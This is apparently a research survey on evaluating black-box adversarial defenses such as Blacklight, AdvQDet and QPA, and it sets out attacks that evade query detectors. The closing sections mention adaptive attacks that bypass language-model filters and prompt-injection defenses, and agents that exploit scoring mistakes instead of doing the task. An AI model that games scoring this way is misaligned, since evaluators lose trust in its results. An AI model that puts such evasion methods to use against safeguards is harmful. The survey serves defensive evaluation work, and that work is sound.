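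Even a low false positive rate causes many wrongful rejections on a large service. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. At that volume, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.37% would reject about 1.1 million legitimate uploads every day.

### What happens after a flag

The same detector can produce very different accuracy under attack depending on whether the service responds to a flag by banning the account, rejecting the query or returning a misleading answer.

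Account bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked Stateful Detection on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary HopSkipJump attack, moving to a new account after each ban. The attack succeeded on every image and used 21 accounts on average, while SurFree needed only three. Accuracy under HopSkipJump would probably be close to clean accuracy if an evaluation allowed one account, and almost zero if it allowed 100.

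Blacklight rejects flagged queries regardless of who sent them, so extra accounts don't help an attacker. An honest user whose query is wrongly flagged loses one answer instead of an account. But each rejection reveals something about which queries the detector treats as similar, and Feng and colleagues designed an attack that uses this information.

Misleading answers reveal less to the attacker, but honest users may unknowingly receive a wrong label. Feng and colleagues also point out that random labels, like randomized defenses, could let an attack succeed on an unaltered image.

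The evaluator also has to decide whether an attack counts as successful if the system would flag the final image. If the service rejects flagged queries, the attack shouldn't count, because the image never gets a label.

### How long the memory lasts

Storage is finite, so the defender has to delete old fingerprints at some point. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes when Blacklight clears its memory. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,092 resets, which would take about three years if the memory cleared once a day, or about six and a half weeks if it cleared every hour.

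Attacks that need fewer queries spend less time waiting for the defense's memory to clear. DPAttack, which evaded Blacklight after Liu and colleagues adapted the attack, needed only about 20 queries per success on commercial services. An attack of that length needs at most about 20 resets, which would take about three weeks if the memory is cleared daily. Reports of 0% attack success should therefore include how long the memory lasts and how many resets the test allowed.

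Some systems delete records based on traffic rather than time. The detector in Lee, Fang and Chang's *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) keeps a limited number of groups of similar queries and drops those that have gone longest without a new member. Testing such a system requires realistic background traffic, because it keeps records longer in a laboratory with little traffic than on a busy service.

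### OARS and the claims of 0%

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against attackers who knew how it worked, and reported 0% success even for one who knew all its main settings except the secret random values. In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), which adapts an existing attack to the detector it is used against. The table shows success rates against Blacklight on 100 images per test, with the same normalized ℓ2 budget as in Blacklight's own tests. The middle column shows results for an older adaptive method that randomly rotates, shifts or zooms each query.

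| Label-only attack | Dataset | Standard | Random transformations | OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SurFree | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1% | 81% |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| SurFree | ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, successful HopSkipJump attacks with OARS took 1,615 queries on average, which would cost about two dollars at common prices. One change that made Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

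Three later detectors claimed 0% attack success against OARS:

- GWAD looks at how each query differs from the one before it, and trains a classifier to recognize the pattern of changes that attacks produce.
- QPA links similar queries in a graph and flags a new query if its part of the graph looks like an attack. It clears the graph every 24 hours.
- AdvQDet uses a neural network, fine-tuned on adversarial examples, to turn each image into a list of numbers that barely changes when the image does. If a new list is too close to a stored one, AdvQDet returns its earlier answer to the stored image.

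*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 paper by Ali, Azad and colleagues at Birmingham City University, tested all three defenses. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded against GWAD on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of its queries. Against QPA on 200 ImageNet images, the attack succeeded on 1.0% under ℓ2 but 32.5% under ℓ∞ at 0.05. A stronger setting of the attack reached 59.5% in one run and 67.5% after four restarts.

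AdvQDet held up much better. It flagged all but the first three of 700 OARS queries, and OARS never succeeded. Ali and colleagues then built DazzlePatch, an attack that makes its queries look unlike one another. They ran it on 200 ImageNet images with up to 700 queries per run, and restarted it with a new random seed on the images it had not yet broken. Each success rate below includes the images broken in earlier runs.

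| Runs so far | ℓ∞ budget in the latest runs | Strengthened Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping added to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The fairest figure to compare with AdvQDet's original claim is 39%, because the AdvQDet paper tested the defense at a budget of 0.05. The 75.5% comes from 22 runs in which the budget rose to 0.09, or about 23 of 255 brightness levels, so it is not the success rate of a single attack at that budget.

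Part of the increase also comes from the classifier's weakness. AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of the strengthened Square Attack's queries, leaving about two useful answers per run, yet the attack still succeeded 49% of the time. Most of these successes must have been lucky early guesses, which no detector of similar queries could stop. DazzlePatch's lead of 26.5 points is better evidence that the detector failed. Testing the undefended network with the same restarts would have separated the two effects more clearly.

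The effect of restarts also can't be calculated from a single run. Ten runs broke 39% of the images. If every image had the same 21% chance of being broken in each run, ten runs would break 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90%. The measured figure is lower because some images are much easier to attack than others.

### The five-part protocol

Ali and colleagues recommend five tests for any stateful defense.

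1. **Measure false alarms.** A detector can stop attacks by flagging nearly everything. AdvQDet's designers had not reported this rate, so Ali and colleagues measured how often a GTSRB image set off an alarm by matching an image of a different class. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, this happened for 90.7% of "speed limit 30" signs and 99.5% of "speed limit 80" signs. At 0.95, the rates were 31.8% and 72.6%. Since AdvQDet returns the earlier image's answer, these drivers would get the label of a different sign.
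2. **Test under ℓ∞.** Robustness is generally harder to achieve under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, and QPA's designers had tested it almost entirely under ℓ2.
3. **Restart the attack.** Detectors have to clear their memory from time to time, and a patient attacker can begin again with a different random seed each time.
4. **Use several realistic perturbation budgets.** A larger ε helps the attacker evade detection as well as fool the classifier, because the attack can finish before its images become very similar. In Blacklight's tests on CIFAR-10, the detection rate for HopSkipJump fell from 100% to 55% when the ℓ2 budget rose from 2.8 to 8.3.
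5. **Run an attack designed to get past the detector.** OARS had broken the earlier detectors but failed completely against AdvQDet, so surviving OARS doesn't show that a new detector is safe.

The protocol is a clear improvement on a single success rate, but the third and fourth tests should stay separate. An evaluator should report cumulative success after each restart at a fixed ε, then repeat the series at other values of ε. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the extra restarts or the larger perturbations broke the defense.

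The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 groups similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence drifts over time, as it does during an attack but not in a series of security-camera pictures. They tested it on 100 sequences of camera pictures for each dataset, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it flagged none. Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. Both detectors caught all 100 attack sequences on each dataset.

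When attacks were mixed with ordinary traffic, an average of 6% of the queries the new detector flagged on ImageNet were benign, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it can't be compared with Blacklight's 0.37%, which is the share of benign queries that were flagged.

The new detector also needs more queries to identify an attack, averaging 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, whereas Blacklight usually needs fewer than ten. An attack that finishes within 20 queries could succeed before the detector flags it.

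Lee and colleagues' test of their defense against an adaptive attack is weak. OARS failed on all 20 images from each dataset, but zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In the same experiment, OARS also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for the Boundary Attack. Its failure against the new defense is therefore little evidence of robustness. Lee and colleagues also report no restarts and no comparison of ε values.

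### What changes when the attacker sees only labels

The attackers in the Birmingham experiments see the model's scores, and Ali and colleagues leave label-only attacks to future work. The 75.5% figure therefore doesn't show how AdvQDet would perform against HopSkipJump or RayS.

A label-only version of DazzlePatch would probably do worse. Label-only attacks need more queries, which gives the detector more chances to flag them. DazzlePatch also uses the scores to raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one. Without this step, its success rate in one run fell from 21.0% to 13.5%. The attacker also has to know which queries were flagged, because DazzlePatch ignores the answers to them. When AdvQDet repeats an old answer, the attacker would notice an identical set of scores but not a repeated label.

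OARS broke Blacklight with three label-only attacks, so stateful defenses aren't safe against such attacks in general. An evaluator should test both kinds of attacker and report the results separately.

### What a flagged query costs

The Birmingham protocol does not include the price an attacker pays for being caught. A normal upload costs almost nothing, but a flagged one may cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore define the cost of an attack as

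cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They use "flagged" for a query that the classifier itself labels as forbidden content, such as a nude image on a social network. They did not study stateful defenses, but the formula also works if the flag comes from a detector.

Ranking attacks by flagged queries can change which one looks best. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many queries each attack needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on an undefended ImageNet network. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. A modified version of OPT, an older attack, needed 686 flagged queries and about 1.7 million unflagged ones. That is 267 fewer flagged queries, so the modified OPT is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti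 and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be cheaper.

The gain was clearer against a commercial detector of adult images. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while a modified version needed 311 queries but had only 79 flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook's rules do, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12.

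The same calculation applies to the Birmingham results for QPA. In the first run at 0.05, the strengthened Square Attack broke 59.5% of images and QPA flagged 17.2% of its queries. DazzlePatch broke only 34.5%, but QPA flagged 2.6% of its queries. If every run used 700 queries, the Square Attack would trigger about 200 flags per broken image and DazzlePatch about 53. The Square Attack is stronger if flags have no consequences, but DazzlePatch is the better choice for an attacker if each flag puts an account at risk.

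The right ranking of attacks depends on how the service responds to flagged queries. If it only rejects them, as Blacklight does, the attacker loses one query per flag, and the total number of queries matters most. If it bans accounts, the number of flags matters more. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can weight them for their own service.

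## Why testing against one fixed attack is not enough

Blacklight and AAA did well against fixed attacks, which are published attacks run with their default settings, but much worse against adaptive attacks, which someone designs or tunes with knowledge of the defense. Blacklight stopped every standard attack in its designers' tests but failed against OARS. AAA lost much of its protection after a small change to Square Attack.

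A designer usually tests a defense against a few published attacks and changes it until they fail. A final test with the same attacks mostly confirms that those changes worked. An attack that works differently can still find adversarial examples, as PopSkipJump did against randomized defenses that had stopped HopSkipJump.

Chance can also inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a defense that all have a true accuracy under attack of 50%, testing each on a new sample of 200 images. The designer will probably publish the version that scores best, and that score will be about 57% on average.

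Athalye and colleagues compare an adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning. The attack should come after the designer has settled every detail of the defense. If the designer later changes the defense, the evaluator needs a new attack that takes the change into account.

### The studies of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found a fault they named "obfuscated gradients" in seven of nine defenses. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method works.

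About a third of new defense papers included an adaptive test in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses using only well-known techniques.

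Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Others were too complicated. One defense combined four terms into a score for each label and rejected images with unusual scores. Its designers attacked all the parts at once and failed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one term had much influence and attacked that term alone, producing images whose scores matched those of ordinary images. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

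Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image to estimate a smooth gradient, much as HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from its probes. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defense from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defense made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

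These were white-box attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues criticize how the thirteen defenses were tested, without claiming that the ideas behind them are worthless. In 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still listed weak evaluations among the reasons for slow progress in defending against small perturbations.

Defenses for language models have the same fault. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defenses. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defenses resisted a fixed attack that hides instructions in the data an AI agent reads, but an adaptive version got past four of them.

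### The Adaptive Arms Race

Most of this history concerns attackers with full access to the model. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) measured how much adaptation helps an attacker who sees only the model's predicted labels. An attacker can adapt by inventing new ways around a defense or by finding better settings for existing methods. They automated the second kind of adaptation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries settings and learns from the results.

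They used two attacks, BAGS and HopSkipJump. BAGS is a random walk along the decision boundary, like the Boundary Attack, but it favors smooth noise and the regions where the starting image differs from the original. The program controlled four BAGS settings, including the lengths of the sideways and inward steps. For HopSkipJump, it controlled the distance and number of probes and the step length.

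The researchers also built the defense. A small network turns each query into a list of numbers, and the system flags the query if its list lies within a given radius of the list for the last flagged query. For flagged queries, the system returns the model's second most likely label. The researchers chose the radius by hand in the fixed version of the defense, while a second learning program chooses it for each query in the adaptive version.

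The table shows success rates in percent for targeted attacks on ordinary networks. Each figure comes from the same 100 test episodes, with up to 5,000 queries per episode. An episode is a pair of an original image and a starting image. An attack succeeded if the ℓ2 distance was at most 3.

| Attack | Defense | BAGS, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | BAGS, MNIST | HopSkipJump, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
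| Standard | None | 5 | 100 | 3 | 73 |
| Tuned | None | 100 | 100 | 78 | 74 |
| Standard | Fixed | 0 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| Tuned | Fixed | 93 | 85 | 29 | 61 |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuned | Blacklight | 98 | 78 | 17 | 52 |

Tuning raised BAGS's success rate from 5% to 100% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. An evaluator who had run BAGS and HopSkipJump with default settings would have dismissed BAGS as ineffective. After tuning, BAGS was stronger than HopSkipJump against both defenses on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump's default settings already worked well on an undefended network, and tuning helped it only against defenses.

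Before the attacks are tuned, the fixed defense appears to stop BAGS completely and HopSkipJump almost completely on CIFAR-10. After tuning, it protected only 7% of images from BAGS and 15% from HopSkipJump. In these tests, the attacker did not know whether there was a defense, and the tuning program learned better settings from the labels alone.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also report that their tuned attack beats OARS, which reached 50% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 with HopSkipJump. That comparison is weaker because OARS relies on detecting which queries the system rejects, and their version of Blacklight returned a misleading label instead. Feng and colleagues had measured 82% for the same attack when rejections were visible.

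### What happened when the defense adapted too

The group then let attack and defense take turns. In each round, one side learned against the best version of the other.

| Round | BAGS, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | BAGS, MNIST | HopSkipJump, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense learns against the standard attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack learns against that defense, now frozen | 30 | 2 | 39 | 36 |
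| Defense learns against that attack, now frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both learn together, best case for the attack | 5 | 23 | 8 | 36 |
| Both learn together, best case for the defense | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever side learned last usually did well. On MNIST, the same defense scores 0% or 39% depending on whether the attacker has had a chance to respond to it, which clearly shows the weakness of testing against a fixed opponent. On CIFAR-10, the attacker also needed to rotate, crop or otherwise transform its queries to make any progress in the later rounds.

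Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report a worst-case attack success rate of 1% to 36% against the defense, a range that also covers adversarially trained networks. The range comes from rounds in which the attack and the defense learned together, so it excludes the 39% that BAGS reached against the frozen defense. A company that trains such a defense once and then runs it without updates would be using a frozen defense.

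When no attack was under way, the adaptive defense lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy only slightly, from 91.7% to between 90.5% and 91.0%.

Several things limit what the study shows about this defense:

- The sample is small. Zero successes in 100 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.
- An ℓ2 budget of 3 is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The tuned attacks ended at average distances of 1.77 and 2.12 against the fixed defense, so their success at 0.5 would probably be far lower than 93% and 85%. The large budget also hides the benefit of adversarial training. Standard HopSkipJump succeeded on every image with or without it, although adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.41 to 0.75.
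- The limit of 5,000 queries covers the attack on each test image. It leaves out the queries that the program used to learn its settings, which a real attacker would also have to pay for.
- The people who judged the adaptive defense had also proposed it. They chose the settings that the attacker could control, and a different attacker might find others.

The defense's network for comparing queries had learned from HopSkipJump queries. On CIFAR-10, OARS with HopSkipJump still succeeded against the trained defense 50% of the time, the same rate as against Blacklight. After the defense was also trained against OARS, the rate fell to 5%. The defense's good result therefore depended on training against the attack it faced.

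The study also offers a proof that some defense of this kind is necessary. It starts from the claim that if a model always returns its true label, HopSkipJump will converge to an adversarial example within any standard perturbation budget ε. It concludes that the system must sometimes give false answers and must remember past queries to decide when. The starting claim is too strong, because HopSkipJump is proved to converge only to a point where small moves no longer help, and that point can be farther away than ε. For example, if the nearest wrong label lies at a distance of 1, no number of truthful answers will give the attacker an adversarial example within 0.5.

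### Signs that an evaluation is broken

Some results show on their own that an attack has failed, before anybody designs a better one.

- **Accuracy stays above chance at a very large ε.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach zero. Most label-only attacks begin with a misclassified image and pass this test automatically, unless they fail to find a starting image. The solid gray image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is a better check for them.
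- **More queries do not help.** The attack may have found the nearest adversarial example, but it may also be stuck. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, standard HopSkipJump's average distance from the original against the fixed defense was 11.1 after 1,000 queries and still 10.3 after 5,000. The tuned version went from 5.7 to 2.1. The flat curve came from poor settings and not from a safe model.
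- **A label-only attack beats one with full access.** Somebody with the model's weights could run the label-only attack too, so the white-box attack isn't working.
- **Random noise within ε fools the model on images where the attack fails.** A search should do at least as well as guessing.
- **Accuracy is higher under attack than without it.** Leaving every image alone would then be a stronger attack than the one in the test.

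Athalye and colleagues reduced one defense's accuracy from 80% to 30%. The defense's own paper already contained a warning sign, since it reported only 67% accuracy against adversarial examples made on a different model, which should be easier to withstand than a white-box attack.

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense paper that showed two of these signs and was still accepted at a leading security conference. The defense paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image solid gray and so limits any model to about 10%. It also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). It attributed this to the defense removing noise from the images, but that doesn't explain how an attack could raise accuracy when the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

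The fault was in the evaluation code. When white-box attackers calculate the gradient, they often have to replace a step that has no usable gradient with a similar smooth one. The code replaced a step that didn't need it. Carlini removed the replacement by editing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The authors then released new code with a component that the paper had never described. It contained the opposite mistake, a missing replacement, and changing one line again broke the defense. A third version changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. The account gives only his side of the dispute, but he published the first two edits, so others can check them.

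Neither of those two mistakes could have affected a label-only attack, because it never calculates a gradient. Running one would have been an easy check, though it might still have missed the problem, since a weak label-only attack can also fail for other reasons. An evaluation can also be wrong without showing any of these signs. For several of the thirteen defenses from 2020, the weakness became clear only after a careful reading of the code.

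### A better test

An evaluation should run several attacks that work in different ways and count an image as correct only if it survives all of them. Similar attacks tend to fail in the same cases. In the arms race on CIFAR-10, BAGS did better than HopSkipJump against the frozen defense (30% versus 2%) but worse when the attack and defense learned together (5% versus 23%).

This rule can overstate how often attacks succeed against a randomized defense. If the defense mislabels an unaltered image on 3% of calls, ten useless attacks, each checked once, would appear to break about 26% of images. The evaluator should pick the best candidate for each image and then test it again with new calls. With a stateful defense, each attack should start with the defense's memory in the same state.

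The evaluator should tune the attack for each defense, choosing the settings on separate images and giving every model, including the undefended one, the same number of trials. Otherwise the comparison can make a defense look stronger or weaker than it is. Tuned BAGS succeeded on 100% of images against the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 93% against the fixed defense, so the defense helped slightly. Standard BAGS succeeded on only 5% against the undefended network, and using that figure as the baseline would suggest that the defense did great harm.

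Evaluators should publish their adaptive attacks, including the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers which break defenses usually show only the final attack, so readers never learn how to find one. Evaluators should report which part of the defense looked weakest, what they tried against it and how many queries each attempt took. They should also include the defense's complete code, since nobody can attack a component that the paper leaves out.

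For a label-only test, PopSkipJump is the obvious starting point against noise, and OARS against a detector of similar queries.

Evaluations should include an adversarially trained model, because almost any defense looks good beside an undefended network. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ImageNet models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Square Attack succeeded on 79.0% of images against the ordinary model and 16.1% against the adversarially trained one. None of the other attacks reached 17% against the adversarially trained model.

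A new defense with 30% accuracy under Square Attack would therefore be a large improvement on no defense but clearly worse than adversarial training, which dates from before 2018. Adversarial training also helps even if the attacker obtains the weights, while a defense based on noise or on watching queries may not. A fair comparison should report clean accuracy for both defenses, since adversarial training lowered it from 91.7% to 87.8% in the arms race experiments.

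The baseline should also be tested with a strong attack. SignFlip, the label-only attack in *RobustBlack*, succeeded on 4.3% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, while the white-box suite AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. A label-only score for this model is a poor measure of how many adversarial examples exist.

Djilani and colleagues also found that how defenses rank under white-box attacks doesn't determine how they rank under black-box attacks. The second-ranked model in their selection combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Several attacks that build their images on substitute models were more successful against it than against models with plain adversarial training, probably because the substitutes resembled its ordinary network.

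Attackers can also adapt by changing the substitute models. Against a highly robust model, the BASES attack succeeded on 1.3% of images when its substitutes were ordinary networks, and on 12.6% when they included robust ones.

### Do real attackers know the defense?

An adaptive test assumes an attacker who knows how the defense works, but many real attackers don't. A company might reasonably say that a fixed attack is closer to the attacks it faces.

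Keeping a defense secret helps for a while. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image defenses for AI agents that read web-shop pages as pictures. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. For both defenses, the two attackers' uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

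Those figures also show how much the company loses when the secret gets out, which can happen when employees leave, code leaks, or the model's answers reveal the defense. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used some queries to identify a hidden preprocessing step and then got around it. Their own tuned attacks didn't need to identify the defense first.

For this reason, security engineers have long assumed that the opponent knows the design. They still keep keys secret, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Likewise, an evaluator can keep Blacklight's random values secret from the attacker, but should assume the attacker knows that it compares fingerprints.

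A test with a fixed attack still measures how well a system withstands someone who downloads a tool and runs it, and it is worth reporting as that narrower result. Leaderboards also need a standard set of attacks, because otherwise each score would depend on how hard someone had tried to break the defense. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved beside the standard score, which is a good compromise.

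The other objection, that no adaptive test is ever complete, is correct. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and a team that fails to break a defense may have missed an attack that works. Designers who attack their own work also have little reason to try hard.

If a defense always gives the same answer to the same input, its measured accuracy is an upper bound on its true accuracy under attack. Adding even an incomplete adaptive test can therefore lower the fixed attack's figure toward the true value, but not below it. If the evaluator also reports the effort spent, such as 30 tuning trials per attack and two weeks of work by people who did not design the defense, readers can judge how much to trust the remaining accuracy.

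### AI agents as testers

The main obstacle to adaptive attacks is that few people are skilled at breaking defenses, and each defense takes them time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but AI agents have since weakened that claim.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language models the description and code of a defense and asked for adversarial images that defeat it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as teaching exercises and 37% of those from real research projects. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, so success on the exercises is a poor predictor of success on research code.

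The benchmark in the first version of Carlini, Rando and colleagues' paper (2025) has 75 defenses. Of these, 24 come from a Google course on evaluating robustness. The other 51 come from a search of more than 600,000 papers, which found 211 suitable ones. The researchers could get only 46 of those to run, but some papers contributed more than one version. A model might have seen published attacks on some of the defenses in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. The researchers may also have run simplified versions of the defenses, so they warn against treating any one successful attack as a final verdict on the original defense.

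These results come from models that are more than a year old, and newer agents would probably do better. The closest 2026 evidence is on language models, not image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote and improved attack programs, starting from more than 30 published methods. Against a model that filters harmful requests, their best program succeeded on 80% of test queries, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a language model trained to resist hidden instructions, another program succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning.

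The agents mostly combined parts of known attacks and adjusted the settings, and they rarely had new ideas. They did much worse without the library of earlier methods. They fall between the tuning program in the arms race, which could only adjust a few numbers, and a human expert who invents a way around an unfamiliar defense.

*Claudini* argues that this kind of attack search should be the minimum for any defense evaluation. The proposal is reasonable for label-only tests because the evaluator can check the result automatically. The agent gets the defense's code, a query budget and a set of practice images, and the evaluator then runs the agent's program on images the agent hasn't seen.

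Agents sometimes exploit scoring mistakes instead of solving the task, and the *Claudini* setup let a person step in if that happened. The evaluator should therefore measure distances, count queries and check the final labels with separate code that the agent can't change.
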